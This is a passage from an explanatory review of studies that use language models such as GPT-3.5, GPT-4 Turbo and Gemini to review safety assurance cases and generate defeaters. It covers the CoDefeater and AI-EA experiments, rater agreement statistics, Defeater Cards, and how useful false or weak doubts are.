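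The full prompt made the reviews much more detailed but improved their accuracy less. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised informativeness by between 1.6 and 2 points and coherence by at most half a point. GPT-4.1's average coherence score didn't change. Some of the gain in informativeness was nearly guaranteed, because the prompt told the models to describe each issue and suggest a fix. Usefulness stayed around the middle of the scale, so a typical review was well explained but only moderately helpful.

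With the plain prompt, the reviews were often too generic to act on. With any prompt, the models sometimes invented problems. The pump's safety case labels two goals G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the second has support, but Gemini reported that both were unsupported. The models also objected to documents that the case mentions, simply because they hadn't been given them.

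The models also missed real problems. All four overlooked some of the undeveloped goals, and although they usually found at least half of the duplicated labels, they didn't reliably find them all. They got their best overall ratings for correct form, where they are least needed, since an ordinary program could find every duplicated label in a fraction of a second.

A language model could add more by criticizing the argument. DeepSeek-R1 found that the Apollo case uses the same operational test logs to support two goals, one about design and one about operation, and produced the sensible objection that the logs might not cover both. But the model didn't have the logs, so it could only write that the argument fails if they are not comprehensive. A reviewer could raise that objection to almost any evidence that appears twice in a case.

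The models also graded the cases. The average grades were all mediocre, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models agreed on individual grades only about as often as chance would produce. Yu and colleagues measured this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and got values between −0.16 and 0.15. This form of kappa is harsh because it counts a 3 against a 4 as complete disagreement, but a developer still couldn't learn much from a single model's grade.

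Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can't replace human reviewers but can help them by pointing out possible issues or speeding up the work. The experiment supports the first claim well but the second less so, because none of the ratings measures time or counts how many real faults a review found. The researchers also warn that people may rely too much on the reviews, and that filtering out bad comments could raise costs.

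A better test would be to plant known faults in a case and count how many the model finds. An experimenter could delete the goal that addresses one of the pump's hazards, or swap a test report for one from an earlier version, and include an untouched case to measure false alarms. The human-written Apollo case already had some suitable faults, such as its one-millimetre limit on prediction error.

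### Evidence outside the argument

For premises, Varadarajan and colleagues rely on human judgement and offer a way to make it more explicit. One of their measures asks how well a piece of evidence E distinguishes a claim C from its opposite:

log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

Suppose the claim is that the drone's battery holds at least 80 watt-hours, and the evidence is a monitor reading of 80 or more. A well-calibrated monitor might give that reading for 95% of adequate batteries and 1% of inadequate ones. The ratio is 95, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. A badly calibrated monitor might give that reading for 95% of adequate batteries and 60% of inadequate ones, so the ratio is about 1.6 and its logarithm about 0.5. These percentages are invented, and in practice someone would have to estimate them from knowledge of the monitor.

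The argument would look the same in both cases. A solver would receive "supply ≥ 80" as a fact, and a model reviewing the text would receive a solution labelled "battery monitor reading". The model might generate a useful question about whether anyone had calibrated the monitor, but neither method can find the answer in the argument. They also can't establish that the test flights took place as described, that the logs belong to this version of the drone, or that nobody left out a bad flight or an unknown hazard.

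With access to the project's files, a model could do some of this checking by looking for the calibration record and comparing serial numbers. If the record were missing or looked wrong, someone would have to take the battery out and measure it.

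## Searching for defeaters and recovering the ones experts wrote

The reviewing models in the previous section commented on everything from duplicated labels to weak reasoning. Other researchers show a model part of an assurance case and ask only for defeaters. Engineers have already written defeaters for a few published cases, so researchers can check how many of those a model finds.

### The basic procedure

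An engineer copies a claim from the case into a prompt that tells the model to act as a safety analyst and list reasons why the claim might not hold. The model returns a list of doubts. The engineer decides what to do with each one and moves on to the next claim. For the claim that the drone has enough charge to complete its mission, the result might look like this (the doubts and decisions are invented):

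| Doubt from the model | Engineer's decision |
|---|---|
| Unless the battery monitor is inaccurate | Keep, and look for the calibration record |
| Unless cold weather reduces the battery's capacity | Keep, because the mission plan sets no temperature limit |
| Unless the drone flies in a gale | Reject, because the mission plan sets a wind limit |
| Unless the charge is too low for the mission | Reject, because this only restates that the claim could be false |

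Deciding which defeaters to reject takes more knowledge of the system than listing them. The engineer can reject the gale because the plan rules it out, but the model was given only the claim.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) argues that searching for defeaters is a relatively safe use of a language model, because a bad answer creates false doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of the defeaters the model lists, but a long list can also persuade people that the search was thorough, and then any defeaters it omits create false confidence.

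Anyone setting up such a search has to choose how much of the argument to show the model. Showing one claim at a time keeps each prompt short, but a model given only the drone's top goal can't challenge the step from the two subgoals to that goal, and it can only guess what the evidence is. Showing the whole argument avoids both problems, but the prompt may then include hundreds of elements.

The prompt can also include documents about the system, or examples of good defeaters for the model to imitate in form and level of detail. Without documents, the model has only the wording of the claim and what it learned in training.

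### CoDefeater

Gohar and Lutz tested the simplest version of the procedure in 2024 by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo one claim at a time, with no examples or system documents.

Most of the claims came from an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Each of its beams carries about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a beam that drifts off course can badly damage the machine. Thousands of monitors around the ring detect lost particles. The accelerator may keep running as long as a signal called the beam permit is present. When the permit disappears, magnets divert the beam into a large block of graphite. All this should take less than 400 microseconds.

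*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes how four people wrote the case from public documents in about three months. The case has 506 elements and uses eliminative argumentation, so the defeaters are part of the argument. Gohar and Lutz used 61 claims and 103 defeaters from it, although Graydon and Lehman put the number of claims at 58. Gohar and Lutz also added their own drone battery argument, which has six claims and twenty defeaters.

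The researchers coded whether each reference defeater matched the model's output completely, partially or not at all (kappa = 0.81). GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the reference defeaters and missed 17 of the 123, or just under 14%.

Recall therefore depends heavily on whether partial matches count. It is about 0.86 if they do and somewhere above 0.5 if they don't. Suppose an expert wrote that the battery monitor may be uncalibrated, and the model wrote that the battery data may be wrong. An engineer who reads the model's version might ask for the calibration record, or might just check that the monitor switches on and miss the weakness, even though the model had partially found it.

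Still, even the lower figure is respectable for GPT-3.5, which was working from single sentences about a very specialised machine.

It failed mainly on doubts about assumptions that the claim doesn't state. Gohar and Lutz illustrate this with a claim about a 10 MHz signal. One unstated assumption might be that only the intended equipment can produce a signal at that frequency. An engineer who knows the hardware could ask whether a stray signal might pass for the real one, which would be a serious question in a system where the presence of a signal means "keep going". A model that has only the sentence can easily suggest that the signal might fail or arrive late, since those doubts follow from the words, but it has much less to go on when the doubt concerns an unstated assumption.

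This weakness matters because the person writing a case is also likely to overlook unstated assumptions, so a second opinion would help most in finding them.

GPT-3.5 also suggested five feasible defeaters for the drone that weren't among the twenty in the reference list. One was a bird attack, which could make the drone use energy on evasive manoeuvres or bring it down. If these five belong on the list, it should have had at least 25 entries, and the human expert's recall was at most 20/25, or 0.8. Some of the model's other suggestions were far-fetched.

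### GPT-4 Turbo and step-by-step prompting

If the model fails because it lacks information about the system, an obvious remedy is to provide more. A group at York University in Toronto tested this with GPT-4 Turbo.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) began by asking the model 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation. Its answers averaged 1.40 on a scale where 1 is totally correct. Despite the paper's title, the model didn't challenge a real assurance case, but it did write some sample defeaters, including a decent undercutting one. To the rule that a bridge can support 50 tons if it passes a load test, it objected that the test might not simulate real conditions accurately.

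In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues took eight random fragments from the Large Hadron Collider case and one from a Canadian air traffic control case, about the danger of two aircraft having the same identification code. They removed the defeaters and asked the model to supply them.

The prompt was much more elaborate than CoDefeater's. It defined the elements of eliminative argumentation and the three types of defeater (rebutting, undermining and undercutting), and gave predicate rules for writing them down. It then instructed the model to go through the fragment one element at a time, decide whether each could have a defeater, and classify any it found. Having a model work through intermediate steps like this is called chain-of-thought prompting.

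The researchers tested the model with and without an example, and with and without information about the system from the papers that describe it. In the example, the claim is that the light turns on, and the defeater is "Unless the bulb is defective". The researchers used three automatic measures to compare the model's defeaters with the reference ones. Two people also rated the defeaters on the five-point reasonableness scale from the drafting experiments.

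| What the prompt included | String match | BLEU | Cosine | Reasonableness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Light bulb example | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| System information | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The light bulb example alone improved the ratings from nearly the worst possible to "moderately reasonable". Information about the accelerator alone improved them less, and adding it to the example made them worse. This suggests that adding background material to a prompt doesn't reliably make up for gaps in the model's knowledge. But the experiment isn't strong evidence that system documents are useless, because with only nine fragments, a few odd answers can shift the averages a good deal.

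The string-match scores are hard to trust. The two prompts without system information scored almost the same, 0.57 and 0.56, although the raters judged one set of defeaters far better than the other. As with the filled-in templates, shared wording probably inflates the scores, because reference defeaters mostly start with "Unless" and reuse the claim's words.

The measures can also give very different scores for the same fragment. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Shahandashti, 2024), the master's thesis behind the experiments, reports the results for each fragment. When the model had system information but no example, its answer for one accelerator fragment scored 0.07 on string match and 0.74 on cosine similarity. The string match score may be low because one text was much longer than the other, which tends to reduce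 it.

### Why the scores were only moderate

Shahandashti suggests that the system information may have been badly structured, and notes that the model sometimes produced the wrong number of defeaters. The thesis proposes a rule for estimating the right number. Graydon and Lehman question what the right number would be. If an expert wrote two defeaters and the model wrote six, the extra four could be noise or defeaters the expert missed, and the automatic measures can't distinguish the two.

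The reference defeaters are probably part of the explanation. There are twenty across the nine fragments, and two have exactly the same wording. Another is aimed at the claim that the interlock system will transmit the loss of the beam permit in under 100 microseconds. The defeater is that transmission may be too slow, meaning not under 100 microseconds. It may work as a heading for more specific doubts in the full case, but on its own it is the kind of doubt a sensible engineer would reject, like the fourth in the invented drone table, and a model could get credit for recovering it just by negating the claim.

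Sixteen of the twenty are rebutting defeaters, so Shahandashti couldn't tell whether the model was better at one type than another. The experiment also hardly tested attacks on evidence, because both defeaters labelled "undermining" describe a magnet or its power connection malfunctioning, which casts doubt on the equipment rather than on a test report or a measurement.

The two raters' agreement also looks very different depending on the statistic. The paper reports a kappa of 0.54, which is moderate, while the thesis reports a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.89 for what seem to be the same ratings. Kendall's correlation measures whether two raters put the items in the same order, while kappa measures whether they gave the same marks. If one rater gave four defeaters 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5, Kendall's correlation would be a perfect 1 and kappa would be about −0.23.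 Kappa is more relevant to an average on a five-point scale, because a consistently harsher rater changes the average.

### Comparing the two studies

CoDefeater's "more than half" can't be meaningfully compared with either the cosine score of 0.64 or the poor ratings, so these results don't show that GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, or better.

| | Gohar and Lutz | Shahandashti and colleagues |
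|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Reference defeaters | 103 accelerator, 20 drone | 18 accelerator, 2 air traffic control |
| Input | One claim | A fragment of the argument |
| Main question for the raters | Did the model find this reference defeater? | Is this generated defeater reasonable? |
| Automatic scores | None used for the match coding | String match, BLEU, cosine |

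When raters check whether a model found a reference defeater, they are measuring recall, which ignores any unreasonable extras. If they instead judge whether each generated defeater is reasonable, they are measuring something closer to the quality of the list, and unreasonable defeaters lower the score. The same output could therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A cosine score measures neither, so 0.64 doesn't mean that the model found 64% of the defeaters.

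Both studies used the same accelerator case, so a fairer comparison would be easy to arrange. Researchers could run both models with both prompts on the same claims and have the same raters code the matches.

### Is the human list a good target?

Graydon and Lehman's criticisms of replication checks for drafted arguments, described earlier, apply equally to that comparison of defeaters. A model may have seen the answers in training, and the examples are small. Graydon and Lehman also ask whether the human examples are good ones to replicate, which matters because a model that perfectly matched a poor list of defeaters would reproduce its flaws.

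The memorisation objection is much stronger against Shahandashti and colleagues' study than against the other. The accelerator case came out in 2023. GPT-4 Turbo's training data also runs into 2023, and Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge that it may include some of their fragments. They argue that reformatting the fragments reduces the problem, but they mainly changed diagrams into text, removed strategies and renamed labels. A model that had memorised the defeaters' wording could still match them to their claims.

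By contrast, OpenAI gives September 2021 as the end of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, so the CoDefeater results almost certainly don't come from memorising the finished case. The training data may well have included some of the public papers about the accelerator's protection system, but the human developers used such papers too, and knowing how a system works is a good way to find its weaknesses. Memorisation is even less likely for the drone argument, because Gohar and Lutz wrote it for the study.

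The accelerator case has 506 elements, which its developers consider medium-sized by industrial standards. But GPT-3.5 saw only one claim at a time, so the size of the case didn't make the task harder, and the experiment didn't test whether a model can find a contradiction between two distant branches or notice that a whole branch is missing.

The quality of the human list is better supported for the accelerator than for most published examples. Viger and colleagues showed their work to CERN experts, who confirmed all the defeaters that the developers had identified beyond the documentation and added only a handful. This makes it unlikely that the list is mostly nonsense. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the experts were responding to an existing argument and might have thought of different problems without one.

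### What a new defeater proves

The best reply to Graydon and Lehman is that models also find defeaters missing from the human list. In CoDefeater, the model can't have copied the bird attack from the drone's reference list, because the list didn't include it. Viger describes another study, in which eight practitioners searched alongside a language model. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from the practitioners.

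This shows that a model can find defeaters missing from the answer key, and that its output can be useful even when its match score is low. It is weaker evidence that the new defeaters are valuable. Anyone can extend a list of doubts indefinitely, and a new doubt matters only if it is plausible and serious enough to act on. In CoDefeater, the researchers who judged the new drone defeaters feasible had also designed the method.

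A new defeater also doesn't show that a language model was needed to find it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with people who have a checklist of common defeaters, and the reference defeaters in the GPT-4 Turbo experiments show why this would be a demanding comparison. Most of them are variations on a few stock questions:

- Could it lose power?
- Could the connection or the hardware that carries the signal be damaged?
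- Could the message arrive too late?
- Could the output be out of tolerance?
- Could the status display be wrong?

By a rough count, an engineer who asked these five questions about each component would find about fifteen of the twenty. Most are also failure conditions that ordinary safety analysis should already cover. If a printed card does that well, a model that recovers two thirds of such a list isn't adding much. The five questions wouldn't lead to the bird attack or to a good objection about the 10 MHz signal. Comparing a model with people who use the checklist would show how often the model finds doubts like these.

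### No repetition with newer models

A literature search found no repeat of either experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the recall and reasonableness scores above describe superseded models. Defeater Cards, later work from the CoDefeater group, addresses documentation. Yu and colleagues tested four models in 2025, but on reviewing whole cases rather than recovering expert defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), the newest work on model-written defeaters, trains a program to grade 171 defeaters that a language model wrote for a 2024 study, and doesn't generate new ones.

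A 2026 model would probably do better. It could read the whole accelerator case at once, along with its source documents, so it might be able to attack the inferences and unstated assumptions as well as the individual claims. But rerunning the old tests wouldn't show how much better it is. The accelerator case has been public since 2023 and the CoDefeater paper since 2024, so a new model that suggested a bird attack on the drone might have read about it.

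A useful repetition would need an unpublished assurance case that a company is willing to lend. Two or more experts would list their defeaters separately before seeing the model's. Researchers could then compare the share of one expert's defeaters that the model finds with the share that another expert finds. If two experts each find only half of the other's defeaters, a model that finds half of either list does as well as a second expert.

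## Judging whether new defeaters are useful

GPT-3.5 suggested that a bird might attack the drone, but this didn't raise its recall because the reference list didn't include bird attacks. A measure that penalised defeaters missing from the list would count the suggestion as an error, along with any nonsense the model produced. Rewarding defeaters for being unlike the known ones would reward nonsense too.

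Someone has to judge each new defeater on its merits. An engineer must be able to tell what the doubt is and which part of the argument it concerns. The doubt must also be reasonable given the rest of the case, and then someone has to find out whether it is true. Researchers have mostly measured whether defeaters are clear, which is the easiest of these three tests.

### AI-supported eliminative argumentation

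The idea of having generative AI look for defeaters goes back to a 2023 position paper, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*. In 2024, Viger and colleagues built a version called AI-supported eliminative argumentation (AI-EA) and tested it with GPT-4 on fragments of two industrial cases. One is the Large Hadron Collider case from the previous section. The other has 317 elements and covers adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front.

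The procedure has four steps:

1. An engineer puts a fragment of the assurance case into a prompt. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt, based on background information, generic doubts and challenges specific to the context.
2. The model lists defeaters, each in three parts: what the problem is, where in the argument it applies, and why it is a reason for doubt.
3. Engineers review the list and decide which defeaters to add to the case.
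4. They answer each one they added, or leave it as a residual risk.

The three-part form is meant to prevent defeaters that nobody could refute or act on. Viger's bad example is that an unconsidered factor somewhere in the cruise control case might undermine one of its claims. Viger's better example is specific enough for an engineer to know which document to open: the case doesn't account for incorrect sensor inputs, so the test objectives behind claim C3150 may be incomplete.

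Reviewers scored each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues print two of the rated defeaters, paraphrased here with their scores:

| Part | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | The radar and machine-learning system may not keep a safe distance (1) | The machine relies entirely on its beam loss monitors to detect dangerous losses (2) |
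| Where | Reliance on a system whose inner workings nobody has analysed, with no claim named (0) | Child claim 9 (2) |
| Why | Engineers can't predict or prevent failures of a system they don't understand (2) | The argument assumes that the monitors always give timely warnings, but they could be faulty (1) |

The collider defeater scores 5 out of 6 and the cruise control defeater scores 3, but the first isn't obviously the better doubt. "The monitors could be faulty" is close to an ordinary failure condition. The cruise control defeater is about whether anyone can vouch for a machine-learning system they can't see inside, and an engineer could probably find the relevant claim in a few minutes. A well-written defeater scores higher and saves the engineer time, but a badly written one can still be right.

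### What reviewers and practitioners made of them

Of the 171 defeaters that reviewers rated, about 52% were concrete in all three parts. About 5% were beyond repair because they were completely irrelevant or incoherent. The rest had at least one weak part but could be repaired.

Viger and colleagues report that the developers of the two cases confirmed only 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. So at least 27% of the defeaters were concrete in all three parts but were not confirmed. Viger therefore calls informativeness necessary but not sufficient. For instance, the doubt about sensor inputs is specific, but it would be mistaken if another branch of the case already covered tests with faulty inputs, and a model given only one fragment of the case can't check the rest.

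The 25% is also an imperfect measure of quality. It could be too low if developers are reluctant to admit errors in their own argument, or too high if they accept a doubt as reasonable because they lose nothing by agreeing.

The eight practitioners from the previous section used AI-EA while developing assurance cases. They found its defeaters clear and easy to review, especially when they used them as a check after a first pass of their own, and added about 32% of them to their cases. Only people found 23% of the defeaters, and only the model found 30%. If both found the remaining 47%, the practitioners found about 70% of the total and the model about 77%.

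This is the best evidence so far that people and models complement each other in this task, though it comes from eight people. The practitioners thought a third of the suggestions were worth recording, but the evidence doesn't show how many were real problems. Critical Systems Labs, a company whose staff worked on the research, has since built defeater generation into its assurance case tool, Socrates.

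### How 56% agreement can be no better than chance

Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed the ratings to measure how much the reviewers agreed. They count 172 defeaters and two raters, while Viger reports 171 defeaters and three raters. The difference of one defeater is too small to matter.

For the "why" part of the 75 cruise control defeaters, the two raters gave the same score 42 times, or 56% of the time. That sounds like modest but real agreement. To check, we need to know how often they would have agreed by luck:

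| Score for "why" | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Agreements expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 36.7 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 42.8 |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two raters' counts for that score, divided by 75. For a score of 2, that is 55 × 50 / 75, or 36.7. Both raters gave most of the defeaters a 2, so they were likely to agree often by chance. If rater 2 had assigned the same 75 scores at random, the two would have agreed on about 43 defeaters on average, and they actually agreed on 42.

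In the formula for Cohen's kappa, p_o is 42/75 = 0.560 and p_e is 42.8/75 = 0.570, so:

κ = (0.560 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570) ≈ −0.024

The raters may each have applied a consistent but different standard rather than scoring at random. For example, one may have asked whether the reason was specific and the other whether it was convincing. Since each gave only one 0, at least 31 of their 33 disagreements were between a 1 and a 2. They agreed that hardly any of the reasons were worthless, but one rater's choice between "generic" and "specific" doesn't help predict the other's.

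The other ratings agreed better, though not well:

| Kappa | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| Collider | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

Agreement is highest on "where" in both cases, which makes sense because a rater can check whether the defeater names a part of the argument. It is lowest on "why", which takes the most judgement. The two raters in the CoDefeater experiment reached 0.81 when they only had to decide whether a model's defeater matched an expert's. Raters seem to agree much more easily on whether two sentences describe the same doubt than on whether a doubt is any good.

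These kappas also affect how to read the 52%. The two raters gave full marks for "why" to similar shares of the cruise control defeaters, 73% and 67%. But the counts imply that only 36 or 37 of the 75, just under half, got full marks from both. A statement like "about half of these defeaters are concrete" may therefore be roughly right for the whole set but of little use for deciding which half to read.

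### Training a program to do the rating

Rohlinger and colleagues respond to this disagreement by automating the rating. BERT, the older language model behind several of the earlier similarity scores, turns the text of each defeater into 768 numbers. A first classifier predicts a score from these numbers. A second one combines that prediction with four facts about the defeater's position in the argument graph:

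- whether it refers to an element that exists in the case;
- how similar its text is to that element;
- how similar it is to the chain of elements from the top claim down to that element;
- how similar it is, on average, to all the elements in the case.

The classifiers score "what" and "why", and a text search for element numbers handles "where". The researchers trained the classifiers mainly on defeaters whose "what" and "why" scores the two raters agreed on. There were 32 of these for cruise control and 42 for the collider, and the researchers added some synthetic examples of rare scores. They tested the classifiers on 92 other defeaters, mostly ones where the raters had disagreed about "what", "why" or both.

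The headline result is an average F1 of 0.84, but this seems to count a prediction as correct if it matches *either* rater, so when one rater gave a 1 and the other a 2, both answers would be correct. Scored against one rater at a time, the same classifier had an F1 between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave a 2 in 169 of 184 predictions, so it seldom distinguished between defeaters.

A program that gave every defeater a 2 would do almost as well. The simplest classifier in the comparison, a logistic regression on the text alone, seems to have done roughly this, and its average F1 is 0.83. If the correct rating is 2 for a share p of the defeaters, that program has a weighted recall of p and a weighted precision of p². The logistic regression's published scores fit this pattern in every test (a recall of 0.80 with a precision of 0.64, for example).

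The researchers also report that the classifier improved agreement by about 40%. On the test defeaters, the human raters' kappa for "why" was −0.50 for cruise control and −0.40 for the collider. These values are low because the researchers had picked defeaters the raters disagreed on. The classifier's kappa with each rater was higher, between −0.09 and 0.10, but a program that always gives the same score has a kappa of 0 with everyone. The one encouraging result is for "what" in the cruise control case, where the classifier's kappa was 0.34 with each rater, while the raters' kappa with each other was only 0.02. The classifier had probably learned something about what the raters had in common.

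Even a much better classifier of this kind would learn only to imitate the raters' judgements of form and relevance. For example, the defeater "Unless the battery monitor's calibration had expired before the flight" is equally specific and relevant whether or not the calibration had expired, so it would get the same score either way. The calibration record shows whether it had expired, but the classifier never receives that record. The classifier could still be useful for sending vague defeaters back to the model for rewriting. But if it gives higher scores to defeaters that resemble the text of the case, it may discard doubts about things the case never mentions, such as birds.

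Consulting more models doesn't settle whether a doubt is true either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system in which many agents try to refute each other's reports of software defects. More than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious vulnerability. A single test on the actual software showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

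### Is a wrong defeater harmless?

Viger argues that wrong defeaters create false doubt rather than false confidence, and that false doubt at worst makes engineers too cautious. The slides illustrate the danger of false confidence with an engineer who asks a model whether a car's automated braking is safe at night. The model answers that it is, thanks to the infrared sensors, but the car has no infrared sensors. If the engineer had instead asked for defeaters, and the same model had replied that the infrared sensors might fail in fog, the engineer would have noticed the mistake and crossed out the defeater, losing a minute.

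Even a mistaken doubt can be useful. Bloomfield and colleagues favour raising doubts deliberately, partly because answering them draws out explanations the author left unstated.

This is convincing when an attentive engineer considers a single doubt, but less so for a long list, because an engineer who has just crossed out a dozen bad defeaters may not read the thirteenth properly. In AI-EA, nine fragments yielded 172 defeaters, about nineteen each. If a quarter are reasonable, the engineer has to find about five good ones among fourteen others, then do it again for the next fragment. None of the figures above includes the good defeaters that reviewers wrongly rejected.

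Software maintainers have already had this problem with AI-written bug reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne paused another bounty programme in March 2026 because it couldn't keep up with the volume. The comparison is imperfect because those reports came from strangers hoping for a reward, whereas an engineer can switch off a defeater generator at any time. The practitioners who used AI-EA also kept 32% of its suggestions, a much higher share than curl confirmed.

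The share of good suggestions may fall as a case improves, though, because fewer real defeaters remain to be found. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this effect at MagicSchool, an education company that uses language models to check the output of its AI products. Once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false-positive rate was enough to swamp them and overwhelm the analysts. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 outputs with 10 real failures, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of the rest would give the analysts about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real failures.

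Newer models do seem to raise fewer plainly false objections. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged AI systems' objections to papers in astrophysics and machine learning. For most systems, the panel found fewer than 10% of the objections clearly false. The errors were concentrated in objections to the mathematics. Frontier systems' mathematical objections were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general objections. Perhaps general objections are seldom false partly because they claim so little, like the "unconsidered factor" in Viger's bad example.

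The same experiment shows that the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much attention a list of objections will take up. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 had a higher error rate on the machine-learning papers (about 13%, up from 9%), but readers had fewer objections to read (69 instead of 131) and fewer false ones (9 instead of 12).

Besides taking up attention, a false defeater can make a system less safe by prompting too much caution. For example, if engineers make a car's cruise control brake more readily because of a false doubt about missed obstacles, the car behind may run into it.

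Weak defeaters are the easiest to refute, so answering them can also add to the false confidence that a long list creates. A case with forty weak defeaters, all refuted, would look thoroughly examined. Gohar and colleagues describe "confidence-inflating" defeaters as an existing problem in assurance cases, and a model can produce any number of them. A single wrong defeater is therefore fairly harmless, but a team shouldn't treat the number of defeaters it has answered as a measure of safety.

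### Defeater Cards

Engineers can judge a defeater better if they know where it came from and what it assumes. Gohar and colleagues noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". In June 2026 they proposed Defeater Cards, a standard form that makes whoever raises a defeater say more than that. Besides basic details such as version, date and status, it has six headings:

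| Heading | What the card records |
|---|---|
| What | The claim or evidence under attack, the doubt, and how it came to light |
| Why | The reasoning, its assumptions, and how serious the doubt is |
| Who | The expertise of the people involved, and any automated tools |
| When | What triggers the problem, how often, and at which stage of the system's life |
| Where | The component and the operating conditions |
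| How | The mitigation, how reliable it is, its limits, and the remaining risk |

The card includes the what, where and why of AI-EA, but it also requires facts about the world. One published example concerns a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight and must detect other aircraft. The claim is that its detection system reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards. The defeater is that the radar, camera and radio signals sometimes disagree, which makes the system switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it.

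The "why" section explains that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, whereas the argument assumes that combining several sensors provides redundancy. The card also records that the problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions. A language model might well have written the explanation, but the 15% could only come from flight records, and engineers have to address the doubt because of that figure, not just because it is plausible.

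A card also makes it easier to criticise the answer to a defeater. The mitigation in this example stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the card also lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter as causes, which the mitigation doesn't address. The card also records that the mitigation isn't available on every aircraft and that some risk of missing another aircraft remains. If the case said only "sensor disagreement: mitigated", a reviewer would have no reason to question the mitigation.

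The cards would also be useful for rejected defeaters. Gohar and colleagues want engineers to write down why they dismissed a defeater, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning and someone can reopen the question if the system changes. The card for the gale could have one line saying that the wind limit rules it out. If a later mission plan dropped the limit, the engineers would know to reconsider that defeater.

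Filling in a whole card for each of nineteen defeaters per fragment would take a long time, and Gohar and colleagues accept that teams must trade completeness against effort. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out or misclassifies awkward defeaters to make the case look robust. A model could make defeater hacking easier by filling in tidy cards for trivial doubts. The researchers have published a card for a drone, one for a molecular program (a computation carried out by DNA) and twelve more from seven systems, but they have not yet run a user study. It would be worth testing whether two raters with the cards agree on "why" more often than they would by chance.

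## Finding the weaknesses that matter

A weakness in an assurance case matters if upholding it would change the decision the case supports. For the drone, a regulator might refuse permission to fly, limit the aircraft to shorter missions or ask for another test. Assurance 2.0 has a similar standard, "indefeasible" confidence, which means no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

Recall doesn't measure whether a model finds the weaknesses that matter, because it counts every reference defeater equally. Suppose nineteen of the drone's twenty reference defeaters would each lead to a small correction, and the twentieth, an uncalibrated battery monitor, would ground the aircraft. A model that found only the twentieth would be far more useful to the regulator than one that found only the other nineteen, but its recall would be 0.05 instead of 0.95.

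Usefulness ratings don't measure whether a defeater matters. Raters have mostly scored whether it is specific, clear or reasonable, and a doubt about a mislabelled diagram can be all three. The Defeater Cards of Gohar and colleagues come closer because they have entries for how badly a doubt damages the reasoning, what follows if it is true, and how likely it is. In their drone example, the severity entry cites test results in which the aircraft took evasive action too late on two of eight flights. But someone has to supply such facts, and Gohar and colleagues warn that a team can work through low-impact issues while overlooking systemic ones.

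### Two models and one project report

Bloomfield's 2025 slides describe a small experiment in which he had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract claims from the HARDENS project's report and then list defeaters. The project built a demonstration safety system for nuclear reactors.

ChatGPT and Gemini both produced defeaters about the verification tools, the completeness of the requirements, the compiler and the assumptions about hardware. Some pairs of defeaters were nearly identical, such as two about missing or incorrect links between project documents. In other pairs, one defeater was a special case of the other. For example, ChatGPT wrote that too much abstraction in model checking could hide real defects, while Gemini named a particular model of the system and wrote that it left out timing and hardware failures.

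Each model's output also included doubts that the other's didn't, so using both produced more doubts than using either alone, at least on this report. Only Gemini's output covered the hand-written code, the system's state at start-up and the logic of the assurance case itself. Only ChatGPT's mentioned misunderstandings among stakeholders and the false confidence that tools can create.

Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they did find the class it belongs to. Bloomfield doesn't name the defeater, but the drone can illustrate the difference between a class and a specific defeater. A model might write that the battery monitor could be inaccurate, when the real problem is that this type of monitor reads too high in freezing weather. An engineer could answer the general doubt with a calibration record made at room temperature, consider it resolved,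 and then fly the drone in freezing weather.

Identifying a general doubt is useful because it might lead an expert to the specific one, so its value depends on who reads the list. The finding also rests on one person's judgement of one project, and both models have since been superseded.

### How many defeaters did both models miss?

Bloomfield then tried to estimate the number of missing defeaters with capture-recapture, a method for counting fish. A biologist catches some fish, tags them and puts them back. If a third of the next catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

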